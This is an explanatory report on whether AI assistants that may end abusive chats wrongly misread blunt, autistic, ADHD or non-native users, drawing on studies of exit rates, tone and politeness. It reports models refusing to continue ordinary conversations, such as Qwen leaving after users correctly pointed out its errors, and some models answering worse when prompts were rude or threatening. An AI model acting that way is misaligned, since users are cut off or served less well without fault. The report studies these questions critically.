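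In one of the abusive conversations, by contrast, the user called Claude a moron, asked for a haiku about autumn, and insulted each one it wrote. Claude kept writing new ones without mentioning the insults and finally replied, "I'm here. What do you need?" Ratings by a second copy of the model suggested that Claude was slightly more conciliatory towards abusive users when it could end the conversation than when it couldn't.

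This differs from the results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which mostly stopped working under abuse. The tests used different models and scripts, and either could explain the difference. Any claim about how "Claude" treats rude users therefore needs to specify the model and its instructions. Mehta's test used one model outside the live product and a short version of the rules, so it can't be used to estimate the missing rate for Claude.ai.

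### What models choose when leaving is easy

When a model may end a conversation only as a last resort, its behavior doesn't show how inclined it is to leave earlier. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tried to measure that inclination on real conversations. Three openly available models (from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families) went through two large collections of people's chats with ChatGPT and similar OpenAI models, answering each user message in turn.

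The researchers gave the model one of three ways to leave a conversation. It could call a tool, write a set word, or answer a question, inserted after its reply, about whether it wanted to continue. The model left at some point in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method.

They think these figures are too high, for two reasons:

- The models were continuing conversations that another model had begun, and in a separate check this raised the exit rate by up to four times. The researchers have no good explanation for it.
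- Some exits were errors. When Qwen answered the inserted question, 1,852 of its 8,319 exits, or 22%, came from misunderstanding it. A user might have been asking for translations, for example, and Qwen treated the question as the next text to translate.

After adjusting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

The 22% figure measures how often one model misread a question about leaving, not the share of users whom a model wrongly took to be hostile. The study doesn't estimate how many of the remaining exits were unfair to the user.

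Ensign and colleagues describe some exits that were probably mistakes. Qwen left conversations with abusive users, but it also left some in which the user had correctly pointed out its error. Asked why, Qwen wrote that it could no longer be sure of giving accurate information and that ending the conversation would stop the user relying on its mistakes. It also left after messages in capitals or discussions of writer's block, which it described as too emotional. The researchers list these as exits that developers shouldn't encourage.

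Direct or frustrated users often make corrections and type in capitals, so this is evidence that a model can be inclined to leave conversations with them. It doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' own explanations may be unreliable.

The set-up also made leaving very easy. The models could leave if they merely preferred "to switch to a new interaction", and the researchers told them that the choice would have no effect on the conversation. In the inserted question, the researchers asked whether the models had "felt disrespected, upset, uncomfortable", which may have suggested the idea. A product that lets the model leave only as a last resort should have a much lower rate of withdrawal.

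The same team tested many models, including commercial ones, on a set of 1,630 messages. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These rates are weak evidence about tone, because 1,460 of the messages relate to harmful requests and the set includes no abusive users.

Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025) looked at tone more directly in *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)*. They showed four small open models 30 short conversations in which the user was friendly, unclear or abusive, and asked each model whether it would like to "repeat interactions with this user's behaviour". The answer was yes 97.5% of the time for friendly users, 60.4% for unclear ones and 17.9% for abusive ones.

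The middle figure covers "unclear" users rather than blunt ones, so it is less relevant to the objection than it looks. In the paper's example, the user asks for a short poem about the moon, receives it and replies without any words. The models almost never classed these users as abusive, yet they declined to repeat the interaction in about four cases out of ten. A model can apparently be reluctant to continue simply because the user has shown no sign of approval, even when it detects no hostility.

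The figure varies too much with the prompt to support that reading firmly, though a person who never says thank you does give the same lack of signal. When the researchers presented the conversation as one block of text, 28% of the answers for unclear users were yes if they told the model that it was part of a study, and 88% if they didn't. In the ordinary chat format, the shares were 59% and 64%.

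A simpler explanation is that three of the four models may have taken the silence to mean that the assistant's answer had failed, since they judged it adequate in at most half of the unclear conversations. In either case, the models were answering a question about a transcript, and none of them withdrew from a user. The study by Rost and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that assistants turn unsmiling users away, though it is a reason to test properly how assistants treat them.

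### What companies disclose about the threshold

AI companies publish system cards, which are long reports on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, discusses ending conversations in a section on model welfare. Another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its situation, with around 25 interviews for each of 41 starting questions. One topic was how much the model values being able to end a conversation.

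Mythos 5.1 said it wished to be able to end interactions with abusive users, which it described as a minimal form of control over its situation and not as relief from distress. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, expressed the same wish, and *Fable and Mythos*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, remarked that it already had the ability. According to Mehta, who quotes the earlier card for Mythos Preview, that model asked for a way to end conversations but said that in most cases it would rather try to help an abusive user than leave.

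Interviews like these can inform a decision about whether to let a model end conversations, but they can't show how often it would do so, or with which users. They are also doubtful evidence of the model's preferences. In 93.9% of cases, Mythos 5.1's responses included the caveat that its positive answers might be due only to its training.

Anthropic's 2025 account is still the fullest public description of the threshold for ending a conversation. Anthropic says the feature's design reflects three findings from tests of Claude Opus 4 before release. The model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed apparent distress with real users who sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. The rule that Claude must first try several times to redirect the user follows from the fact that these reactions came mainly when a user persisted after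 repeated refusals.

All three findings concern when the model tends to end a conversation. Judging whether the threshold is fair to users also requires knowing how often the model leaves people who have done nothing wrong, and the announcement has no figure for this. The feedback that Anthropic invites can reveal individual mistakes, but it will miss anyone who assumes the decision was final or doesn't want to argue about their manners.

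In July 2025, a user posted the text of the tool online. According to Ensign and colleagues' summary, Claude Opus 4 also had to give an explicit warning before ending a chat. This warning is probably the best protection for someone the model has misread, because it is the only point at which they learn there is a problem and can still explain.

Microsoft seems to have set a much lower threshold for Bing in 2023. Ensign and colleagues cite instructions, posted on Reddit as Bing's own, that required the chatbot to end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". If the text is genuine, the rule was triggered by tone, no matter who had caused the tension. Users complained at the time that Bing ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think the main purpose of ending them was to prevent controversial output.

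In Auren, a companion app built on Claude, the model can block a user for a period it chooses. Permanent blocks are possible but tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the terms. A mistaken block does less harm if it is short, but even a short one shuts the user out of every chat, not just one.

Anthropic is more open about its thresholds in other areas. In the card for Fable 5.1, it explains that it chose a wide safety margin for the classifiers that guard against computer crime, so they will block some harmless requests, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. This tells users that the company would rather block a harmless request than allow a harmful one. For ending chats, the words "last resort" imply the opposite preference, to tolerate some abuse rather than cut off the wrong person. A measured rate of wrongful endings would show whether the model behaves that way.

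### Rude wording and the quality of answers

An assistant that keeps working may still work less well for a rude user without anyone noticing. The evidence is mixed and has shifted over time. Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that rudeness often hurt performance, but Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found a four-point advantage for very rude prompts on GPT-4o.

That advantage has mostly gone. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50 questions ten times for each tone. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts, 82.2% with very polite ones and 80.4% with neutral ones.

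They then put 570 questions from a standard test of general knowledge to four models. Each question either had no added opening line or began with one in any of six tones, from flattery to threats. A rude opening was "If you're not completely clueless, answer this", and a threatening one promised to destroy the model if it got the question wrong. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
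|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flattery lowered Flash-Lite's score the most, to 60.5%, so hostility isn't the only tone that can hurt a model's performance. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models, reports broadly similar results. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in 5, mostly by small margins, and Gemini's scores were fairly stable.

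These experiments used single multiple-choice questions, and Dobariya and Kumar told the models to reply with just a letter. A one-letter answer can't include a curt remark, skipped steps or a request to calm down, so the scores may miss much of what happens in a long conversation. The scores also come from cheaper models that are no longer the best available.

The results for neutral prompts are the most relevant to blunt users. These prompts had no courteous opening line, but they were not fully direct because the researchers' standard instructions to the model contained a "please". On the 570 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano scored highest with neutral prompts, and the two Gemini models scored within about two points of their results with polite ones. Leaving out the courteous opening reduced these models' accuracy little or not at all, whereas insults and threats sometimes reduced it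 a good deal.

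## Whether neurodivergent people's writing is taken for hostility

Researchers wrote the messages used in the tests of tone, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often assistants end chats with autistic users, users with ADHD and everyone else. Evidence for the third premise, that mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, therefore has to come mainly from studies of people. Those studies would need to show that neurodivergent people write more bluntly on average and that readers mistake this bluntness for hostility.

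### Traits that could look hostile

Autism, ADHD and Tourette syndrome are separate conditions, and each could lead to a hostile-looking message in its own way.

Clinicians diagnose autism partly from differences in social communication. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* lists several that could show up in a chat, including monologues on a favourite topic, literal interpretation, idiosyncratic language and remarks that others find inappropriate. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that autistic people also often communicate in a direct, literal way that some non-autistic people find rude and other autistic people welcome. A user who communicates this way and cares about one detail might write "Row 9 still says 4,321. It should say 4,312." until the assistant gets it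 right. These repeated corrections are blunt, but they are only about row 9.

People who take words literally may also miss an assistant's objection to their tone. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention* cites good evidence that autistic people understand conventional indirect requests, such as "Could you open the window?", but finds no consensus on how they interpret hints. An assistant that says "I do my best work when we're both respectful" is hinting that the user should change their tone. A user who misses the hint will carry on as before, and in the transcript they will seem to have ignored a warning.

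Distress and overload can make a message even terser. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an autistic person who typed to ChatGPT, "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help". Few readers would find that hostile, because the writer explained the situation. On another day, the same person might send only "HELP. NOW." or swear.

If the writing of people with ADHD is taken for hostility, impulsivity is the more likely reason. The diagnostic criteria include blurting out answers and interrupting. In a chat, that might mean sending a sharp reply without thinking it over, or sending five fragments instead of one message. This is an inference from how people with ADHD behave in conversation, not a finding about how they write to assistants. It also fits only some of them, since others are mainly inattentive and might ask the same question twice because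 they lost track of the answer.

Tourette syndrome causes tics, which are sudden movements or sounds that a person can't easily suppress. Only a minority of people with Tourette have tics that involve obscenities or insults, and these are mostly spoken. Dictation software could still bring them into a chat, where an involuntary insult would look the same as an intended one. Such a tic would have "no discernible purpose", which is one of the signs of cruelty in Anthropic's announcement.

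People with the same diagnosis vary widely. Some autistic people write long, careful messages, perhaps because others have misread them before. Many hide their autistic traits to fit in, which psychologists call masking. Since autistic people are a small minority, most blunt messages probably come from people who aren't autistic.

### Autistic people's emails, essays and posts

There is little research on how autistic adults word requests and corrections in writing. The most relevant source is *Electronic communication in autism spectrum conditions*, a letter to a journal by Livingston, Ashwin and Shah (2020). They sent identical emails to autistic and non-autistic adults when arranging research appointments, and noticed that the replies differed.

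Autistic people's replies had noticeably fewer social niceties and less preamble. But the writers kept firmly to formal address, such as "Dear Dr", and the letter describes them as equally polite in this respect. They often corrected the researchers' grammar or reported a broken link in an email signature, and also corrected typing errors in their own earlier emails. Some gave their arrival time to the minute, such as 14:08, or gave a location as map coordinates.

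The University of Bath's statement publicising the letter, *Dear Dr how our email style reveals much about our personalities*, gives "I hope you are well" as an example of a missing nicety and reports that non-autistic people rarely made such corrections. It also calls the autistic writers' use of formal address "stronger" than other people's. By either account, the emails were less chatty but not clearly less polite.

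The missing niceties and unrequested corrections partly support the objection, but this evidence also shows that a writer can be both direct and courteous. However, an email to a researcher usually opens with a courtesy such as "Dear Dr", and a chat message has no standard equivalent. A writer who relies on that opening for politeness may send an assistant only the correction.

The evidence is weak. Livingston and colleagues call their observations "largely anecdotal", give no counts, and knew which writers were autistic. They explain that a formal study would need the writers' consent, and that people would probably write differently if they knew their emails were being studied. They also mentor autistic students, who often report misinterpreting messages or having others misinterpret theirs.

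Other kinds of writing may contain no signs of autism for readers to react to. *Analysis of Autistic Adolescents' Essays Using Computer Techniques* mentions an unpublished test in which psychologists experienced in diagnosing autism read adolescents' stories and tried to tell which writers were autistic. Their success rate was close to chance. An adventure story is very different from a complaint about a spreadsheet, but the result is a reason not to assume that autistic people's writing is always recognisable.

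*Mirroring Minds* (2026) compared posts in Reddit's ADHD forum by 7,758 users with ADHD to posts in its autism forum by 5,706 autistic users. Software counted words in 115 categories. The paper reports each difference between the groups' averages as an effect size, *d*, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The users with ADHD wrote more about time (*d* = 0.76) and achievement (0.60). The autistic users referred more to other people (0.56) and scored higher on a measure of confident language (0.41). When people posted in the other group's forum, their style became more like that group's. Some of these differences may reflect subject matter, since people with ADHD have reason to discuss deadlines. The study compared the two groups only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either is blunter than people in general. But its results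 count against treating "neurodivergent writing" as a single style, or one that people can't vary.

### The double empathy problem

Researchers long explained autistic people's social difficulties as a failure to understand others. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the failure is mutual, because people with very different experiences and expectations tend to misread each other. He called this the double empathy problem and defined it, in a passage that *Mutual (Mis)understanding* quotes, as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors".

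*Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review, reports that eye contact and small signals of attention such as "mm-hm" go with better rapport between non-autistic people, whereas less use of these signals predicts better rapport between autistic people. Someone who expects the signals may take their absence for coldness when the other person means nothing by it. The equivalent in writing might be a user who never types "thanks".

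*Do you feel me?* points out that Milton's idea began with personal experience, anecdotes and limited interview material. Researchers have since tested it in several ways, and some results support only part of it. In one study, non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, as Milton would predict. But autistic observers were equally poor at reading the autistic faces, so sharing a diagnosis didn't help them.

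The best-known test resembles the game of Telephone. A researcher tells a story to one person, who retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and the researchers count how many details survive each retelling. Some chains contain only autistic people, some only non-autistic people, and some a mixture. If misunderstanding comes from the mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, mixed chains should lose the most details. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* gives the make-up of the original 2020 study, and Crompton and colleagues describe both that study and their much larger repeat of it.

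| | Original study | Repeat, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 311 (154 autistic) |
| Chains | 9, with eight people in each | 54 planned, with six people in each |
| Places | One | Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas |
| Material | A fictional story | A fictional story and a factual passage |
| Knew their partners' diagnoses | All | About two-thirds |
| Details passed on | Mixed chains lost them faster | No significant difference between kinds of chain |
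| Rapport | Lower in mixed chains | Highest in non-autistic chains |

The original result became influential, but it rested on only three chains of each kind. The repeat study's main preregistered prediction failed. The data favoured a model that ignored the kind of chain, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, a difference the researchers had not predicted.

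Differences in rapport were modest. On a scale from 0 to 500, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Listeners who knew their partner's diagnosis gave ratings about 20 points higher than those who didn't.

Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden an effect of matching people by diagnosis, since age, gender and ethnicity also affect how well strangers get on. Younger autistic participants may also have masked more. Either could be true, but both are after-the-fact explanations, and the larger study deserves more weight. Its results make a general breakdown of understanding between autistic and non-autistic people less likely.

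It is much less informative about tone, because a listener can repeat every detail of a story and still think the speaker was cold. The participants also had nothing to argue about, whereas the worry about assistants is over people who are complaining or making corrections.

Whether a language model resembles a non-autistic listener is also unknown. It has learned mostly from text by non-autistic people, so their habits might be its standard for politeness. But it has probably also learned from many posts by autistic people, including explanations of how others misread them, so it could be better than the average stranger at recognising when a question is meant literally.

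### First impressions with and without a voice

Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment that most weakens the objection, reported in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults each giving a one-minute mock audition for a reality or game show. The groups had similar ages and IQ scores, and each included 17 men.

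The researchers took the first ten seconds of real content from each audition and presented it in one of five forms: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image or a written transcript. Each of 214 students judged all 40 people in just one of these forms, without knowing that the study was about autism. They scored each person from 0 to 3 on six traits, such as likeability and awkwardness, and on four questions about contact, such as whether they would start a conversation with the person.

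Across all five forms, the autistic adults were rated 1.46 on average and the others 1.76. The largest gap was in awkwardness (*d* = 2.96), while the students judged the two groups about equally intelligent and trustworthy. The autistic adults were rated lowest on video with sound, at 1.36, and highest in transcripts, at 1.59. Transcripts were the only form in which the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Sasson and colleagues concluded that the style of autistic people's speech, more than its content, made the bad impression.

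In two further experiments, neither of which used text, observers judged autistic adults less favourably from photographs and autistic boys less favourably from clips of two to four seconds.

A chat window removes the voice, face and posture cues that seem to have driven these judgements. *There is just too much going on there* (Radford, Reidinger and colleagues, 2025) analysed forum discussions in which autistic adults describe how such cues cause misunderstandings. If the bias depends on what people see and hear, typing should protect autistic users from much of it. The direction of the bias also doesn't support the objection. None of the ten questions asked about hostility, and on the closest one, about dominance, the students judged autistic people to be more submissive than others.

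The result can't settle the question for text chat, though, partly because the study was small. The gap in the transcripts was small (*d* = 0.29), but with only 20 speakers in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from a slight advantage for autistic people to a large disadvantage. A study this size would detect a true gap of 0.29 only about one time in seven.

The transcripts were also very unlike a conversation with an assistant. Each covered ten seconds of speech, perhaps 25 words, in which people introduced themselves to an imaginary television audience. They weren't asking for anything or responding to repeated mistakes, so the transcripts couldn't show any difference in how autistic people make requests or pursue a correction. The judges were students, who may react to text differently from a language model.

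### Longer transcripts and younger speakers

Later studies found that text doesn't always remove the gap. *Negative first impression judgements of autistic children by non-autistic adults* (Boucher, Lukacs and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children aged 6 to 11 talking about their favourite things. The 61 students who read transcripts judged the autistic children more awkward, less trustworthy and less likeable, and were less willing to spend time with them.

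In this study, students rated whether each child seemed aggressive or dominant, which is close to rating hostility. Students who heard the autistic children or saw them on video rated them as significantly more aggressive, but students who read transcripts did not. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the objection's claim, and its result for text goes against that claim.

The transcripts kept every "umm", false start and mispronunciation, which may explain some of the poor impressions. People edit much of that out when they type. Judges with more autistic traits, or better past experiences with autistic people, showed less bias. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* reviews a study in which a younger group of judges, aged 6 to 9, were less keen to befriend autistic children, and this held for transcribed speech too.

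*Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers* used longer samples, transcripts of adults' job interviews that lasted between 5 and 30 minutes. Employers who read them without knowing who was autistic rated the autistic candidates lower for confidence, communication skills, likeability and ease of working with them. Longer text may give readers more to dislike, but the autistic candidates also had less work experience, and so perhaps less practice at interviews, which could explain part of the difference.

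C. E. Whelpley and C. P. May reached a more encouraging result in 2022. Some people in their study watched mock interviews with autistic and non-autistic candidates, while others read the transcripts (Summerlin, 2025, *Evidence of Bias in Job Interviews*). According to *Seeing is Disliking*, a summary for practitioners by Behaviorist Book Club, reading the transcripts could reverse the outcome in the autistic candidates' favour.

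The studies conflict on whether autistic people make a worse impression in text, and the answer may depend on the length of the sample and what the speaker is trying to do. They give much less support to the idea that readers see hostility. Readers might avoid someone they find awkward or hard to work with, but Anthropic's rule is about cruelty, and awkwardness is not evidence of cruelty. Awkwardness might matter more if an assistant leaves conversations that seem unproductive, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done in Mehta's test.

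These transcripts all record speech, mostly from people who were trying to be liked. In a more relevant test, readers would see real messages that autistic and non-autistic people had typed while correcting a mistake, and rate how hostile each writer seemed.

### What autistic users have found in chatbots

For some autistic people, the freedom to be blunt is part of a chatbot's appeal. Ma and colleagues collected 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025, and analysed the first-person accounts by people who described themselves as autistic. One wrote that there was no need to mask with an AI, because "It won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly." Others used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, to calm down, or to work out what someone else's message meant.

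Many also used ChatGPT to make their own drafts gentler. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three contacts in the past week had brought only a vague reply while "my end users are furious". ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead. To get that help, the user has to type the angry version first. An assistant could mistake that version for a message to itself, but nothing in the study suggests that ChatGPT did.

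Some users who softened their messages came to feel that they could no longer send an email without help, and one called the result "the ultimate masking". *TwIPS* (2024) argues that autistic people shouldn't carry all the responsibility for preventing misunderstandings. It describes a texting app, tested with eight autistic people, that helped them clarify messages and reflect on how their own writing might come across.

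Ma and colleagues group the risks that users described into three themes: chatbots can reinforce delusions, replace a person's own voice, and conflict with a person's sense of justice, for example over environmental damage. The themes don't include being scolded or cut off. If ChatGPT had often scolded or cut off autistic users during those years, some sign of it would probably have appeared among these risks.

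The researchers searched for posts about ChatGPT, so the absence of such complaints is weaker evidence about other products. Claude's chat-ending feature existed for only the last six weeks or so of the period. The search also required a post to mention autism, so it would have missed anyone who complained about a chatbot's reaction without connecting it to being autistic.

The same posts suggest why it might hurt when an assistant wrongly ends a conversation. Someone who turns to a chatbot because it doesn't take offence would lose what they came for. A11y Paradise's *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, which summarises an interview study of neurodivergent users, reports that eight participants used AI as a substitute for human interaction, sometimes to avoid burdening friends. Such users may have fewer alternatives when an assistant stops responding.

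### Complaints about being misread

A few neurodivergent writers have published complaints about chatbots. These accounts can show that a problem is possible, but not how common it is.

The blogger heychat argues in *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation* that chatbots learn the majority's social habits as the default and treat neurodivergent directness as an outlier. This is a reasonable hypothesis about training, but heychat doesn't test it. In *goodbye ai*, Snow objects to a refusal by Claude and quotes Claude agreeing that its design reinforces users' self-doubt. The quotation adds little to Snow's account, because models readily agree with criticism of themselves. In *Whose Human?*, Derrick wants chatbots to offer a direct or minimal style from the start, and companies to test them regularly with neurodivergent users.

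None of these complaints is about a model ending a chat because of the user's tone. Snow's is the closest, but it is about a refusal.

People whom chatbots have refused for reasons other than tone describe harm similar to what the objection raises. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who used chatbots for mental health support, and with mental health professionals. Many users felt wrongly classed as a risk, and they described feeling frustrated, insulted and watched. One had used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide until it began steering the conversation away from religious practices that mattered to them. Users wanted a chance to explain what they meant before the chatbot shut the subject down. The study didn't focus on neurodivergent people or on tone, but it is evidence that being misread by a chatbot can hurt.

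Developers may not be looking for this problem. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), an interview study of people who create human-like AI, seven participants showed some awareness of neurodivergent people's traits, but twelve had not considered their specific accessibility needs. One said they didn't know enough about autism to say how the technology would affect autistic users. The sample was small and consisted mostly of academics with doctorates, so the study can't show what the large AI companies do.

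### Whether telling the assistant would help

A user could try to prevent a misunderstanding by writing "I'm autistic, and I'm not being rude" at the start of the conversation. This would give the assistant information the rest of the transcript lacks, but disclosure can also change a model's behaviour in ways the user didn't ask for.

Wohn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested whether models give different social advice when a prompt mentions that the user is autistic. They turned 12 documented stereotypes about autism into everyday choices, such as whether to go to an event, and generated 345,000 answers from six models, with and without the disclosure. When told the user was autistic, the models more often advised people to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance.

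Some of the shifts were large. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* reports that one model recommended declining a social invitation nearly 75% of the time when the user disclosed autism, and about 15% of the time otherwise. Another advised against pursuing romance nearly 70% of the time after a disclosure. The 11 autistic adults who looked at the results disagreed about them, and Wohn and colleagues describe the advice as a mixture of affirmation and stereotype.

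The advice about confrontations is the most relevant to tone. PsyPost describes it as consistent with stereotypes of autistic people as potentially dangerous or unable to handle conflict gracefully. A model that has learned the stereotype about handling conflict might respond more leniently to a blunt user who mentions being autistic, while one that has learned the stereotype about danger might respond more cautiously to the same messages. The experiment can't show which is more likely because it measured the advice models gave users, not how much bluntness they tolerated.

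## Whether non-native and culturally direct writing is taken for rudeness

The objection also applies to people writing in a second language. Linguists have studied their requests more closely than anyone has studied those of autistic people. The studies measure how direct the requests are, and some also ask recipients what they thought of the sender. Those recipients were people, mostly university staff, so any conclusion about AI assistants is an inference.

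### From commands to hints

Much of this research uses a coding scheme that Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published in 1989, after a project comparing requests and apologies across languages. A coder first finds the "head act", the words that actually make the request, and then assigns it to one of three levels:

| Level | How the listener recognises the request | Examples |
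|---|---|---|
| Direct | The wording makes it plain | "Send it." "I want you to send it." |
| Conventionally indirect | By convention, a question about ability or willingness counts as a request | "Could you send it?" "Would you mind sending it?" |
| Hint | The listener works it out from the situation | "The meeting starts in ten minutes." |

The coder records softeners separately from directness. Some are part of the request itself, such as "possibly" or "I was wondering if". Others come before or after it, such as a reason or an offer of something in return. A direct request can therefore be considerate, as in "Send it when you get a minute, I know you're swamped."

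*Request strategies across languages* (2013), a teaching blog, reports that conventional indirectness was generally the most common level of directness in the comparison. Speakers of Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish used it for over half of their requests, and speakers of Australian English used it much more often. The Australians also softened their requests more often than speakers of Hebrew, Argentinian Spanish or Canadian French, according to a 1984 paper by Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain, excerpted by CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota.

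These differences are a matter of degree. Most requests were questions even in the more direct languages, so a writer's first language is a poor guide to any one message. The most indirect wording is also not always the most polite. Blum-Kulka argued in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* that politeness includes being clear, and that a hint makes the listener do extra work.

### Correct grammar with the wrong force

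In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas defined "pragmatic failure" as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said" (quoted in Shleykina, 2021). She distinguished two kinds. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker picks wording that has a different force in the new language. In sociopragmatic failure, the speaker misjudges the situation, for example by treating a large favour as a small one.

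An example from Polish shows the first kind. *Mr Paul, please inform me accordingly*, a study of students' emails, retells the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's story of a Polish host who offers a visitor the seat of honour with the words "Mrs Vanessa! Please! Sit! Sit!" In Polish the imperative is courteous here, and repeating it makes the welcome warmer. A literal English translation loses that courtesy. An English-speaking host would probably ask "Won't you sit down?", and English speakers say a bare "Sit!" mostly to dogs. In English the repetition suggests impatience, and "please" does little to soften it.

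Someone who carried the same habit into a chat might respond to a wrong total with "Please! Check! Check again!" and mean it as encouragement. A reader used to English conventions would see commands, repetition and exclamation marks, all of which are common in angry messages.

Thomas pointed out that a grammatical mistake makes a speaker seem less proficient, whereas pragmatic failure reflects badly on the speaker as a person. Fluent learners are at a disadvantage here, because their good grammar removes the clue that would suggest an innocent explanation. Some learners even seem domineering, which is closer to hostility than abruptness is. One reason, according to Thomas (1984) in *Cross-cultural discourse as 'unequal encounter'*, is that they unknowingly address English-speaking equals with forms that native speakers associate with a superior talking to a subordinate.

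### What students wrote, and what readers thought

*Please answer me as soon as possible* (Economidou-Kogetsidis, 2011) examined emails in English from Greek Cypriot students to staff at an English-medium university in Cyprus, collected over several semesters. Economidou-Kogetsidis coded the forms of address, how direct the requests were, and the words and supporting remarks that softened or sharpened them. The emails were markedly direct, especially when students wanted information. They lacked softeners such as "possibly", often left out greetings and closings, and sometimes used forms of address that aren't acceptable in English. Economidou-Kogetsidis argues that such emails can seem impolite because they appear to leave the lecturer no choice.

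*Mr Paul*, a later study from the same line of research, gives fuller counts. Eleven lecturers at a university in Cyprus forwarded 200 student emails containing 264 requests, of which 63% were direct, 33% conventionally indirect and 3% hints. The 63% overstates how curt the students were, because nearly a third of the direct requests were plain questions, such as whether a French course would run in the autumn, and only 14% of all requests were imperatives. About 60% of the emails opened with a formal address such as "Dear Dr Brown", though most of the requests in them were still direct.

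The study suggests two explanations for this mixture of formality and directness. Greek speakers may show respect by coming quickly to the point, which spares a busy person a long preamble. Or the students, many of them presumably writing on phones, may have treated email as a formal kind of text message. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show whether the habit was carried over from Greek or is one that most students share.

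In *Variation in evaluations of the (im)politeness of emails from L2 learners* (2016), Greek Cypriot students and native English-speaking lecturers judged the same direct, unsoftened emails. In most cases the lecturers found the emails significantly more abrupt and less polite than the students did, and they thought less well of the sender's personality. A learner who rereads a message after a vague warning about tone may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

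Hendriks (2010), in *An experimental study of native speaker perceptions of non-native request modification*, tested the effect of particular softeners by changing only the wording of the request in work emails based on ones by Dutch learners of English. In the first experiment, 110 native English speakers rated senders who wrote either "can you" or "could you". The choice made no difference to how agreeable, competent or domineering the sender seemed.

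In the second, 158 native speakers rated four versions on a scale from 1 to 5. "Power" combines ratings of how controlling, authoritative and dominant the sender seemed.

| Wording | Agreeableness | Power | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you …?" | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.32 |
| "Can you possibly …?" | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.23 |
| "I was wondering if you could …" | 3.41 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| "I was wondering if you could possibly …" | 3.46 | 2.79 | 3.45 |

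Only the differences in agreeableness between the "can you" and the "I was wondering" versions were statistically significant. Readers rated the plainer senders up to four tenths of a point lower for likeability, but didn't find them more domineering. As with the transcripts of autistic speakers, plain wording made people like the writer somewhat less without making the writer seem aggressive.

Hendriks tested only mild bluntness, though. Every version was phrased as a question and explained the reason before making the request. "Send the report" with no explanation might have been received worse, and a fourth "Wrong. Send it again." worse still. The emails to university staff have the opposite limitation. Students were writing to people with authority over them, and Brown and Levinson's formula predicts that such readers will expect more softening than an AI assistant should.

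### Whether readers make allowances

Hendriks suggests one reason the softeners mattered so little. The emails contained typically Dutch turns of phrase, and some participants said they had ignored anything odd that they attributed to the writer's English. They may have judged the senders less harshly for the same reason. This is a conjecture, since no group of readers saw the same requests from a native writer.

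The results in *Email requests* (Winans, 2020) fit this. The study compared 32 native English speakers with 25 learners on first-year writing courses. Among the native speakers, using more grammatical softeners was associated with higher politeness ratings from instructors. The learners used fewer softeners than the native speakers, yet the instructors rated them as more polite. The instructors may have held learners to a different standard, or the learners may have been more courteous in other ways, such as in how they opened their emails. The instructors also came from varied language backgrounds, which may have made them unusually tolerant.

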